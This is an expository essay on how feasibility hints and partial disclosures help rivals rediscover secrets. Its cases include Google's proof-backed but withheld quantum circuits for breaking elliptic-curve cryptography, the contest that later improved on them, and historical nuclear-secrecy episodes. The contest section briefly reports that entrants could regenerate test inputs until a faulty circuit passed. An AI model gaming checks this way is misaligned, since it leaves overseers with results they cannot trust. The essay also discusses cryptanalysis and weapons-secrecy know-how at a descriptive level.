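Dantzig's mistake acted as a strong feasibility hint, because students expect a homework problem to have a solution that they can find within days using what they have been taught.

The story is true as far as anyone can tell, although the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2008) notes that it circulates as an "urban legend". It is weak evidence that the mistake helped, because nobody can know how Dantzig would have done if he had arrived on time. The claim that he would have become discouraged was the moral of a sermon by a minister who had sat next to him on an aeroplane and was writing a book about positive thinking.

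Dantzig was also unusually well prepared. He estimated that his father had given him more than 10,000 geometry problems while he was at high school, and in 1947 he invented the simplex method, a widely used way of finding the best plan under given constraints. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish the main result of the second problem, which he had reached independently and presumably without thinking it was homework. If other students have mistaken an unsolved problem for homework and failed to solve it, they probably handed in nothing, and their stories did not spread as Dantzig's did.

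### More teams

A feasibility hint can also bring in searchers who would not have started without it. A company will start a project only if its chance of success times the value of success is more than the cost. Suppose the research costs $5 million and a heat-proof bar would be worth $20 million. If the chance that any method exists is 20%, even a team certain to find a method if one exists can expect only $4 million, so it stays out. After the announcement, a mediocre team that gives itself a 30% chance can expect $6 million, which justifies the cost.

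Competition limits how many teams enter. If only the next company to succeed makes any money, four equally good teams might each expect to earn $5 million, just enough to cover its costs. If a fifth joined, all five would expect a loss. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled how a company responds to a rival's partial success. The company learns that it has fallen behind, but may also conclude that the project is easier than it had feared. Whether it then works harder or less hard depends on which effect is larger.

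How much sooner the first success comes depends on how the teams divide the work. The table gives the average time to the first success, in years, for the list of 1,024 candidates.

| Number of teams | Teams divide the list | Each team uses its own random order | All teams use the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 19.6 |
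| 64 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.6 |

If k teams divide a list of N candidates, they need about N/(2k) rounds of tests on average to find the right one. If each team instead works through the whole list in its own random order, they need about N/(k + 1) rounds, because they sometimes repeat each other's failures. With many teams, this takes nearly twice as long as dividing the list, as Korman and Rodeh (2017) also found in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*. Even so, 64 uncoordinated teams would finish about 32 times as fast as one team.

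Rivals who think alike lose much more. Chemists who studied from the same textbooks will probably test the same promising candidates first. In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud and Korman (2015) calculated that k searchers who share the same ranking of candidates but can't coordinate can search at most (k/4) × (1 + 1/k)² times as fast as one. That is only 1.125 times as fast for two searchers and about 16.5 times for 64. Even this requires them to spread out deliberately, because extra teams add nothing if they all start at the top of the ranking and work down.

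After a direction hint, all the teams search the same part of the list, so they duplicate more of each other's work, but the first success still comes sooner. With 16 candidates left, 16 teams testing in random orders take about three weeks on average to reach the first success, compared with 17 weeks for one team. Together they run about 24 tests, while a single team would run eight or nine.

### The radiation problem

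People don't always use the information they have, as psychologists have shown with a puzzle that Karl Duncker published in 1945. In the puzzle, a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, weak rays would harm neither the tumour nor the tissue, and an operation is impossible. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

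In Gick and Holyoak (1980), *Analogical Problem Solving*, some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general sends the army down many roads at once in small groups. The story contains the idea that the doctor needs. Across several experiments, the researchers varied whether students read the story and whether they were told to use it.

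| What the students received | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No relevant story | 0% of 10; 8% of 50; 10% of 10 |
| The story, without the instruction | 20% of 15; 35% of 20; 41% of 17 |
| The story and the instruction | 76% of 47; 92% of 12; 100% of 10 |

Pedone et al. (2001) give another common summary, in which about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with the story, and roughly another 50% solve it after the instruction.

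The clearest comparison comes from an experiment in which students memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. Only one story was relevant to the problem they then had to solve. Some students were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of these 12 solved the problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't told. Both groups remembered the relevant story about equally well. The hint didn't describe the solution or identify which story to use.

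The instruction raised the success rate from 20% to 92%, although it gave at most the answer to a yes-or-no question, which under the limit above should no more than double the rate. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The limit still holds, because it compares the best possible searches with and without a hint, and the students without the instruction were not searching as well as they could have. They had the idea in memory but didn't think to use it. Real searchers can therefore gain much more from a confirming hint, or from a remark that draws attention to an old textbook, than the number of bits would suggest.

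Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the instruction helped a great deal. Without it, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't. However, Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people already stuck on a problem used related clues without being told to. Gick and Holyoak had looked for this effect by giving the story to students who had already spent ten minutes on the problem, but had not found it. If Christensen and Schunn are right, chemists who have been stuck for months may pick up on a passing remark more readily than students who have just memorised a story.

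These experiments used a puzzle whose answer fits in one sentence, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single problem. The students needed only the idea and didn't have to build anything, so the results can't show how much a hint helps with a recipe or with tacit knowledge.

### Ideas that nobody has listed

The rival's chemists spent two years testing fats because staged cooling wasn't on their list. A hint that rules out candidates cannot help someone whose list doesn't contain the right one. These chemists needed a hint that added a candidate, and there is no obvious way to measure the information in such a hint in bits, since they would never have tested staged cooling however long they searched.

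Someone who knows that a method exists can at least notice that their list of candidates may be incomplete. Suppose the chemists think there is a 30% chance that the right method isn't on their list. After half of the candidates have failed, this rises to 46%, and looking for new ideas makes more sense. If the bar had not been on sale, they might have concluded that heat-proof chocolate was impossible, as Ellis and everyone else had concluded about encryption without a shared secret.

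### Hints that mislead

Hints can also be wrong, or searchers can misread them. In *Guessing with a Bit of Help*, Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018) calculated how much a one-bit hint shortens the search of a long list when the hint is sometimes false. If a searcher tries the half that the hint favours first, then the other half if necessary, a hint that is wrong with probability δ reduces the average number of guesses to ½ + δ times the number needed without it. A hint that is always right therefore halves the search, one that is wrong 10% of the time reduces it to 60%, and one that is wrong half the time saves nothing.

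Errors lengthen the search by a larger factor when the hint narrows it further. If the 6-bit hint about chocolate is wrong 10% of the time, the average search takes about 2.3 years instead of 17 weeks. The chemists still finish within 32 weeks nine times out of ten, but otherwise they have to start on the other 1,008 candidates.

This assumes they do go back. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a different story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, although the problem ruled out an operation. Five of the ten students who had read no story did the same. Even students who had read a good story, the one about the divided army, thought of fewer alternatives. They made 1.17 other proposals on average, compared with 2.12 for students without a story. A false hint could therefore keep a rival's chemists from thinking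 of the right candidates, as well as wasting their time on the wrong ones.

### Costly tests

The value of a hint also depends on how long each test takes. If a computer can check one candidate an hour, a 6-bit hint about 1,024 candidates saves about 504 hours, or three weeks. Suppose the chemists have narrowed their ideas down to a coating, a new fat and staged cooling, and each test requires a pilot factory that takes two years to build and run. A confirming hint that picks out the right idea provides only about 1.6 bits, but it saves them an average of one test, or two years.

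## A result proved without its method: Google's withheld quantum circuits

On 31 March 2026, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a widely used kind of cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. It proved that its design worked but kept the design secret. Two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a design that needed about the same resources.

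This case is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much hints reveal, because it is unusually well documented. Google recorded what it was disclosing, Schrottenloher recorded where his ideas came from, and a member of Google's team later said whether Schrottenloher had found the same method.

### What Google withheld

*Elliptic-curve cryptography* protects Bitcoin and Ethereum, among many other things. A user picks a secret number k, takes a standard point on a curve, and adds k copies of it together under a special rule for adding points. The result is the user's public key. Ordinary computers can't recover k from the public key in any practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could, using a procedure that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one.

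A quantum computer would run Shor's procedure as a *circuit*, a fixed list of elementary operations. How demanding a circuit is to run depends mostly on how many *qubits*, or units of quantum memory, it uses and how many *Toffoli gates*, which are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time. Earlier designs had reduced one number by greatly increasing the other. Litinski's 2023 design used relatively few gates, while Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published one in 2026 that used very few qubits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced two circuits that kept both numbers low.

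| Circuit for the whole attack | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Litinski | about 2,500 | about 200 million |
| Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher | about 1,100 | more than 100 billion |
| Google, version with fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Google, version with fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million |

Most of the computation goes into a single step, adding two points, which Google's circuits repeat 28 times. Google withheld the more efficient circuit it had found for this step.

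### How the proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

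In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 test additions, checked the answers, counted the qubits and gates, and published upper limits on both. It generated the test additions from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick ones that the circuit happened to get right. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. Rarer errors hardly matter, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few.

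A proof like this gives rivals a hint about feasibility that they don't have to take on trust. Two days after the announcement, Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked a mailing list for cryptographers whether anyone had independently reviewed the result, and admitted to being generally "quite doubtful" about attacks whose details are withheld. Marin Ivezic, who writes about quantum security, replied that for this type of claim the proof was arguably stronger than peer review.

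In mid-April, however, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found flaws in the proof software and used them to forge a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which Google's checking software accepted. Google has since fixed the flaws, and Trail of Bits says they did not affect Google's scientific claims. Until the fix, though, the proof was weaker evidence than it looked. The best reason to believe Google's figures now is that Schrottenloher has published circuits that need similar resources, which anyone can test.

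### What Google revealed anyway

The full technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the framing of its proof "does leak two pieces of information". First, the secret circuit does ordinary reversible arithmetic, which the quantum computer carries out on many inputs at once. Second, the attack handles the secret number in blocks instead of one bit at a time. The researchers argue that neither fact would surprise an expert, since all earlier designs for this attack had the first feature and recent ones commonly had the second.

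They also published a good deal more than these two facts:

- the cost of the point addition, and the formula for getting from there to the cost of the whole attack
- the costs for four different key lengths, and the rule that the design needs about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key
- the restricted family of circuits that theirs belong to, which an ordinary computer can simulate
- the general technique they used to clear temporary memory

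The list of authors was a hint too, because anyone could look up what else they had written.

Outsiders quickly began to draw conclusions from the figures. While building the forgery, Ryan noticed that one common type of earlier design needed 512 extra qubits to keep its division step reversible. A circuit of that type could not be as small as Google's unless someone had found a way to avoid those extra qubits. Ryan had correctly identified where the improvement had to be, but didn't know what it was.

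Two people on the mailing list made predictions on 2 April that turned out well. Marcel Tiepelt found the results "not so surprising" and thought Google had probably used optimisations like those in a 2025 paper about breaking RSA. He was right to suspect published techniques, although the most important one was in a different paper. Jeffrey Burdges wrote that a well-funded attacker could always hire people who would eventually reproduce such a result. These comments are stronger evidence than similar ones from June because they were made before the outcome was known.

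### Schrottenloher's circuits

In his paper, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gave two circuits that correspond to Google's two.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
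| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

He used about 1.5% more qubits than Google and, by his own account, 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The counts in the table give about 11% fewer, but they leave out the gates needed to look up stored points. Including those gates reduces the difference to about 10%. Google's figures are upper limits, so its real circuits may be slightly better than those figures suggest.

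Google's circuits use fewer qubits and gates than Litinski's design. Schrottenloher recovered about 99% of the saving in qubits and slightly exceeded the saving in gates, a closer match than most reconstructions achieve.

Schrottenloher took the overall structure of the attack from Google's paper, which made clear that Google had used a standard version of Shor's procedure and not a "compressed" one. This direction hint was particularly useful to him because he had helped write the compressed version, which uses 1,100 qubits and more than 100 billion gates.

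The core idea came from Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. This was another Google paper, first posted that October, and four of its eight authors also worked on the secret circuits. Their goal, unrelated to Bitcoin, was to find a problem on which a quantum computer could demonstrably beat an ordinary one. The most resource-intensive step was a version of Euclid's algorithm, the ancient method for finding common divisors. They saved memory by splitting it in two, first recording the algorithm's choices and later replaying them on other values. Schrottenloher adapted this method from polynomials to whole numbers, where the algorithm performs the division needed to add two points.

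Other parts, including the addition circuits and the order of operations within the step, came from older papers. His own contributions were an efficient way to compress the record of choices and some new shortcuts in the arithmetic. He wrote that without the arithmetic improvements, his circuit would have used about as many qubits as Google's but more gates. One shortcut works only because Bitcoin's curve is based on a prime very close to a power of two. The version of his smaller circuit that works for any prime needs 3.6 million gates, a third more than Google's.

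So a published idea brought him close to Google's memory use, but he needed his own skill to match the gate count. His circuits need about 4.4 qubits per bit of the key, plus a smaller term, and Google had published a figure of about 4.5. Such a close match would have helped him confirm that he was on the right track.

### Gidney's account

Craig Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper, responded on 1 June, the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match the circuits and wrote that the details differed a little but "the key ideas are the same". Holders of a secret rarely confirm that someone else has found it. Gidney's statement shows that Schrottenloher had found essentially the same method, not just a different one with similar resource requirements. The confirmation was also a hint to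 everyone else about Google's method.

Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and had meant to publish it, as he had with similar ones. Colleagues objected that publishing it might help attackers more than defenders, and proving the result without releasing the circuits was a compromise. The lead time was therefore about a year, but only two months of it came after the announcement.

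The team did not expect the circuits to stay secret past 2026. Circuits for different purposes use the same parts, such as adders and multipliers, so an improvement to one circuit usually improves others. According to Gidney, the team knew that anyone could work out the method by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". To keep the circuits secret, Google would also have had to withhold a paper on a harmless subject.

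Gidney gave three more general objections to announcing a result in this way:

1. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, and Gidney thought that publicity could easily multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred.
2. Sometimes it is enough to know that a solution exists. Gidney gave the example of Dantzig's homework, and added that often the hard part is knowing to work on a problem at all.
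3. The proof reveals who has the secret. If large quantum computers already existed, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten.

### How much the announcement helped

On the day of Google's announcement, outsiders learned that the result was possible, roughly what kind of design achieved it, and exactly what resources it required. Many of them also heard about the problem for the first time. This case therefore can't isolate the effect of a feasibility hint.

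The timing is weak evidence that the announcement mattered. The core idea had been public for more than five months before the announcement without anyone publishing this use of it, and somebody published it within two months afterward. But if a reader had been equally likely to make the connection at any time between October and June, the chance of it coming after the announcement by luck would still have been roughly one in four.

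Schrottenloher was also much better prepared than most. He already held the record for the fewest qubits, so he hardly needed Google's announcement to know that the problem was worth working on. Just days after the announcement, Han Luo and four colleagues published a different way of saving memory in the same division step, which they had presumably started working on well before it. The next improvement might have come in 2026 even without the announcement.

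The technical paper by Khattar and colleagues may have contained an even stronger hint. The abstract of the November 2026 version states that the improvements also apply to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm, the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. If the October 2025 version already had this sentence, Google had published both the idea and directions for using it.

Most likely, part of the method had already been published, and the announcement gave people a reason to look for the rest. A specialist then needed two months to work it out. Rediscovery would likely take longer if the core idea had never appeared in print, or if testing a candidate required a factory instead of a simulation on an ordinary computer.

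There is better evidence that the announcement brought in new searchers. Gidney described one public contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper.

### The ECDSA.Fail contest

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes this contest, which the company Eigen Labs launched on 30 May. People and AI agents submitted circuits for point addition, and software checked them using a testing method from Google's paper. Accepted circuits became public so others could build on them. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better.

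| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.993 billion |
| Best entry by 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |

By 26 July, more than 100 contributors had cut the score by 86%, to just under half of Google's. This doesn't show that the crowd worked out Google's secret on its own, because the contest started only two days before Schrottenloher's paper came out, and entries using the record-and-replay idea appeared only after that. Until they adopted it, contestants had not got below about 2,000 qubits. To beat Google with that many, they would have needed fewer than 1.5 million Toffoli gates, well under half the number they started with.

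They therefore almost certainly passed Google's figure after 1 June, when they could read a complete design with working code. The contest shows how quickly a crowd can improve a published method, but it provides very little evidence about reconstructing a secret one.

Long and colleagues report that the AI agents searched the research literature, but that the record contains no case of an agent independently applying the idea from Google's 2025 paper to elliptic curves. This is a weak test, since few people had joined in the first two days and they had not yet built good tools for searching the literature. Once the idea was available, the agents quickly implemented and refined it. An AI-assisted entry later combined it with another known technique and brought the score down to 1.259 billion.

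The contest scores aren't strictly comparable with Google's, partly because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, which reduces the resources the circuit needs. In the efficient version of the attack, the quantum computer has to select that point while holding many possibilities at once. Entrants could also change a part of the file that didn't affect the calculation, get a new set of test inputs, and repeat this until a slightly faulty circuit passed. The best July entry failed on about 0.19% of 100,000 fresh inputs.

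The organisers addressed the first problem by building a version of that circuit that can select the point as the attack requires. It has 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Allowing for its errors, they put its score at 1.961 billion, about a third below Google's rather than half. They still describe the comparison as contextual, because researchers count errors and resources differently and Google published only upper limits.

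In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a point-addition circuit that uses 893 qubits and stays within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates.

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both papers, so the contest was not entirely separate from Google's project. No public evidence suggests that this connection gave entrants the method early, and the key idea arrived late, which is evidence against it.

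### Whether secrecy was worth it

Google's team had published its earlier attacks in full, including the most efficient ones on RSA. Babbush and colleagues argued that quantum computers had since progressed far enough for detailed instructions to be dangerous. They compared withholding the circuits to the usual practice with software flaws, where the finder keeps the details private until the maker has had time to fix them. Replacing the cryptography in a currency like Bitcoin takes far longer than fixing a program, so they thought it was justified to withhold the details for longer.

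Google's researchers did want the resources an attack would need to be public, because people who overestimate its difficulty may put off defending against it. But unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in a currency, so the researchers provided a proof. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same.

Gidney concluded the opposite, that the benefits were negligible and "We should just publish openly". Gidney still put the chance of a quantum computer capable of such attacks within years at more than 10%, though not above 50%.

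The value of withholding the circuits depends largely on how long they need to stay secret. Google's target for moving to safer cryptography is 2029, so two months of secrecy does little for people who need about three years, unless a working quantum computer happens to arrive within those two months. Google could reply that the secrecy also did defenders little harm, since they had the figures they needed from the first day. The secret might have lasted longer if the team had also withheld its 2025 paper, but then researchers with no interest in breaking cryptography would have lost a useful technique.

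Trail of Bits made a different criticism, that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details. It accepted that a delay can be useful, but argued that defenders may need the details and that other researchers can improve on a result more easily when they can see how it works. The contest is a good example of such improvement. Within two months of Schrottenloher's paper, entrants had cut the resources needed for the attack's most demanding step to substantially below what Google's version needed, though some of Google's team might see this as a reason for secrecy.

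## Piecing a secret together from public sources

Most of what Schrottenloher needed to match Google's circuits had already appeared in papers on other subjects. Outsiders can sometimes assemble a secret from facts that nobody thought worth hiding, and governments have worried about this since the 1940s.

A fact can be harmless on its own because it leaves too many possibilities open. Suppose the chocolate maker's rival still has its list of 1,024 candidates. By itself, the sales director's remark about the ingredients would leave 64 of them, the supplier's boast about cooling tunnels would leave 128, and the 45-degree figure would leave 256. If the three facts rule out candidates independently, together they would leave two. A manager who considered the 45-degree figure alone would see little harm in printing it on the wrapper, but a rival who had the other two facts could use it to narrow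 eight candidates to two. In practice hints often overlap, so three facts would probably leave more than two candidates.

A set of 1,000 published facts contains 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so nobody can try them all. Someone piecing a secret together has to suspect that there is something to find, pick out the few facts that matter, and know the subject well enough to see how they fit and what is still missing. A way to check the result also helps, since a wrong combination can look as convincing as the right one.

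### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to see whether newcomers could design an atomic bomb from public sources alone. Officials had wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France tested one in 1960 they began to speak of the "Nth country".

The National Security Archive (2025) has published newly declassified documents on the project. The laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of the three had worked on weapons before.

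They could read anything unclassified, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. The managers worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would hint that an idea was right.

The laboratory had planned on one year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and their design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their last briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice described the design as workable.

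Nobody built the device, so this verdict rests on the judgement of experts who knew what a working design looked like. The experiment also left out most of what a country would have to do, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the nuclear material, the factories and the workshops. An appendix to the report puts the cost of facilities to produce the material at about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

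Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The laboratory was selective, and he ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers said a real government might care more about quick results.

The physicists thought they had two advantages over the scientists who built the first bombs during the war. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read a large technical literature published since 1945. The laboratory had no second team that lacked these advantages, so the experiment can't show how much knowing that a bomb was possible helped. The physicists also recorded "possible security leak[s]" they had come across at the laboratory and in print. Government reviewers have kept the details of these leaks secret, so it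 is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the physicists were limited to public facts.

The reviewers also removed every entry from the report's list of sources, although the physicists had used only unclassified publications. This makes sense if choosing the right publications was a large part of the work. At the time, the laboratory allowed people to disclose only that the experiment had used unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Any government considering an attempt could take those two facts as a hint that success was possible.

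### Howard Morland and the *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist with an undergraduate degree in economics, set out in 1978 to discover how the hydrogen bomb worked. How states had developed it was still secret. Morland (2005) later told a law school symposium that he had wanted to demystify the bomb and promote disarmament.

Morland began with a student's remark at a university seminar and articles in two encyclopedias. One article was by the physicist Ralph Lapp, who did not know the secret and had never seen the unsigned drawings that accompanied his text. Morland also interviewed five prominent experts, but none of them both knew the secret and wanted to help. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, then gave him a $500 travel allowance, and he took the public tours of six of the seven factories that made or assembled the bomb's parts.

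Morland's first two ideas were wrong. In November 1978, he showed an encyclopedia drawing to a veteran of the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos and asked whether the man could add detail. The veteran mentioned something the drawing lacked, and Morland recalled that the rest "came to me in a flash". The remark helped because Morland had already spent months on the problem and could see at once which of his ideas it supported. He therefore did not work from published sources alone.

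George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to figure out the secret, and none had succeeded. But they were political science students, and few of them can have spent as long on it as Morland did.

In early 1979, the magazine's editor sent Morland's drawings to Rathjens, who passed them on to the government. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In March a judge issued an injunction, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes as one of the few in American history to prevent the publication of a story.

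The lawsuit gave Morland's account undeserved credibility. In public sworn statements, government experts described the article as a fairly detailed account of how American weapons worked. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore who supported publication, thought this description was false and that the article was more likely to mislead a would-be designer than to help one. He complained that the government had told the world "with much fanfare" that a man with an economics degree had found the secret, which would encourage other countries to look for it.

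The case also helped Morland find his mistakes. He gathered from the proceedings that errors in his description mattered, and began a list of corrections. An anonymous sender mailed him a newspaper clipping and vouched for its accuracy. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. In September, after a newspaper published another researcher's letter on the subject, the government dropped the case. Morland could then read censored versions of the secret court papers, which led him to make more corrections.

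*The Progressive* printed the original article in its November 1979 issue and a full page of corrections one month later. Morland concluded that several of the ideas the government had tried to suppress "were wrong anyway". Even so, his article became the standard public account of the bomb.

### Whether anyone would connect the articles

During the case, Kidder argued by letter with Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and supported the injunction. Morland (2002) published their letters in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. The two men largely agreed about what each public document contained but disagreed about whether anyone would put the documents together.

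Two magazine articles from 1976 were central to the argument. *Laser Focus* reported a principle that a Soviet physicist had described in a talk about fusion energy, but the article did not mention bombs. *Science* connected this research with hydrogen bombs without describing the principle. Bethe thought a foreign reader would have to be "very astute" to combine them, and added that the most creative scientists don't usually read very much.

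Kidder answered that a government that wanted a hydrogen bomb would set up a group of capable physicists to search the fusion literature systematically and study the relevant articles side by side. He put the probability that they would miss the articles or fail to deduce the secret at "nil". The *Science* article cited the Soviet physicist's published paper, so a reader did not need to find *Laser Focus*.

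Bethe agreed that Kidder had identified the source of their disagreement, but he still thought Morland's article would hand the idea "on a platter" to countries whose scientists might not find it on their own. In his last note, a few handwritten lines, Bethe told Kidder that "you are right" about the *Science* article and an encyclopedia entry with revealing drawings. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but the note is too short to be sure Bethe meant that.

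Kidder was probably right about how a serious government would search. But he already knew the answer when he chose the articles, which made it much easier to see which facts fit together. A better test of his claim would be to give a group of physicists the whole fusion literature without telling them what to look for.

Bethe also asked what the government should have done, since it could hardly let people publish any military secret just to avoid drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that it should act if it could show that the information was important and still secret. He said that if it was going to lose the case, it would have done better to let the article appear "without comment".

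### Neither confirming nor denying

The usual policy had been to say nothing. In the late 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, decided not to comment when outsiders speculated about weapons. The historian Wellerstein (2015) explains in *H-bomb headaches* that its officials thought telling outsiders they had hit on classified information was much the same as revealing it. The policy later became a formal rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbade people with access to nuclear secrets to "confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of classified information in public.

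Other parts of the government give similar answers. In the 1970s, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. American lawyers still call such a refusal a "Glomar response".

A policy like this works only if officials treat wrong guesses the same way as right ones. Suppose a journalist asks the chocolate maker's sales director about a coating, a new fat and staged cooling. If the director laughs at the first two ideas and declines to comment on the third, the journalist has the answer. The Atomic Energy Commission sometimes made this mistake by saying "no comment" about one paragraph of an article but not another.

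The same information can also reveal more when it comes from an insider. In 1950, *Scientific American* published an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, who had no connection with weapons work, and then one by Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had the magazine delete several passages from Bethe's article, including basic information that Ridenour had published a month earlier. By repeating what had been an outsider's opinion, Bethe could have indicated to a foreign reader what the secret research had found.

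This reasoning can lead officials to protect facts that anyone can look up. The physicist Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, wrote a history of the project, and in 2015 the Department of Energy wanted him to remove about 10% of it. Wellerstein saw nothing in the book that looked secret. Ford refused and published it in full, and *The New York Times* ran a story about the dispute.

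Refusing to comment is harder when a colleague asks. In 1977 a German fusion researcher told Kidder he knew the Americans had classified a certain approach, and asked whether the German programme should concentrate on it or avoid it. Either answer would have hinted at which direction to take. Kidder said he couldn't comment on the approach and suggested the Germans study the underlying physics without prejudice. But the researcher already knew which approach the Americans thought worth keeping secret.

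### Share prices, silence and a deleted sentence

Outsiders can also learn from traces that the holders of a secret leave without realising it. In the early 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, wanted to know which metal was essential to the new hydrogen bomb, but the colleagues who knew wouldn't tell them. One of the economists, Armen Alchian, used a government yearbook to find which companies produced the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and then compared their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America stood out. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

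The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the analysis from old newspapers. The prices in them don't match Alchian's memory. He recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the successful test. The shares actually fell to $3.50 in September 1953 and ended the year at about $5. They did not reach $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the first American test of a bomb that used lithium. Either Alchian misremembered the prices or he wrote the memo later than he thought.

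In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether the smaller rise in late 1953 was unusual enough to support the inference. The rise was unusual enough from mid-November until mid-December in a simple test, but when Struby included prices from later in 1954 in the estimate of normal movements, it was generally not statistically significant until the end of March. Investors may just have expected good results, since the company reported on 30 November that its revenue per share for the first nine months of 1953 was eight times that of the year before. But some of that revenue may have come from the weapons programme, which had decided in 1951 to produce lithium for possible use in the bomb.

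Alchian correctly inferred from a share price that the metal was lithium, but the inference was modest. Picking one metal from four equally likely ones takes only 2 bits of information, and *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium. The share price therefore did more to confirm an existing idea than to reveal a new one, and it identified only an ingredient, not a method. RAND's reaction then further confirmed the answer for everyone who had read the memo. Alchian recalled that the episode made his reputation among the engineers.

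In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from a lack of publications that American and British researchers were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. While serving in the air force, he went to a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

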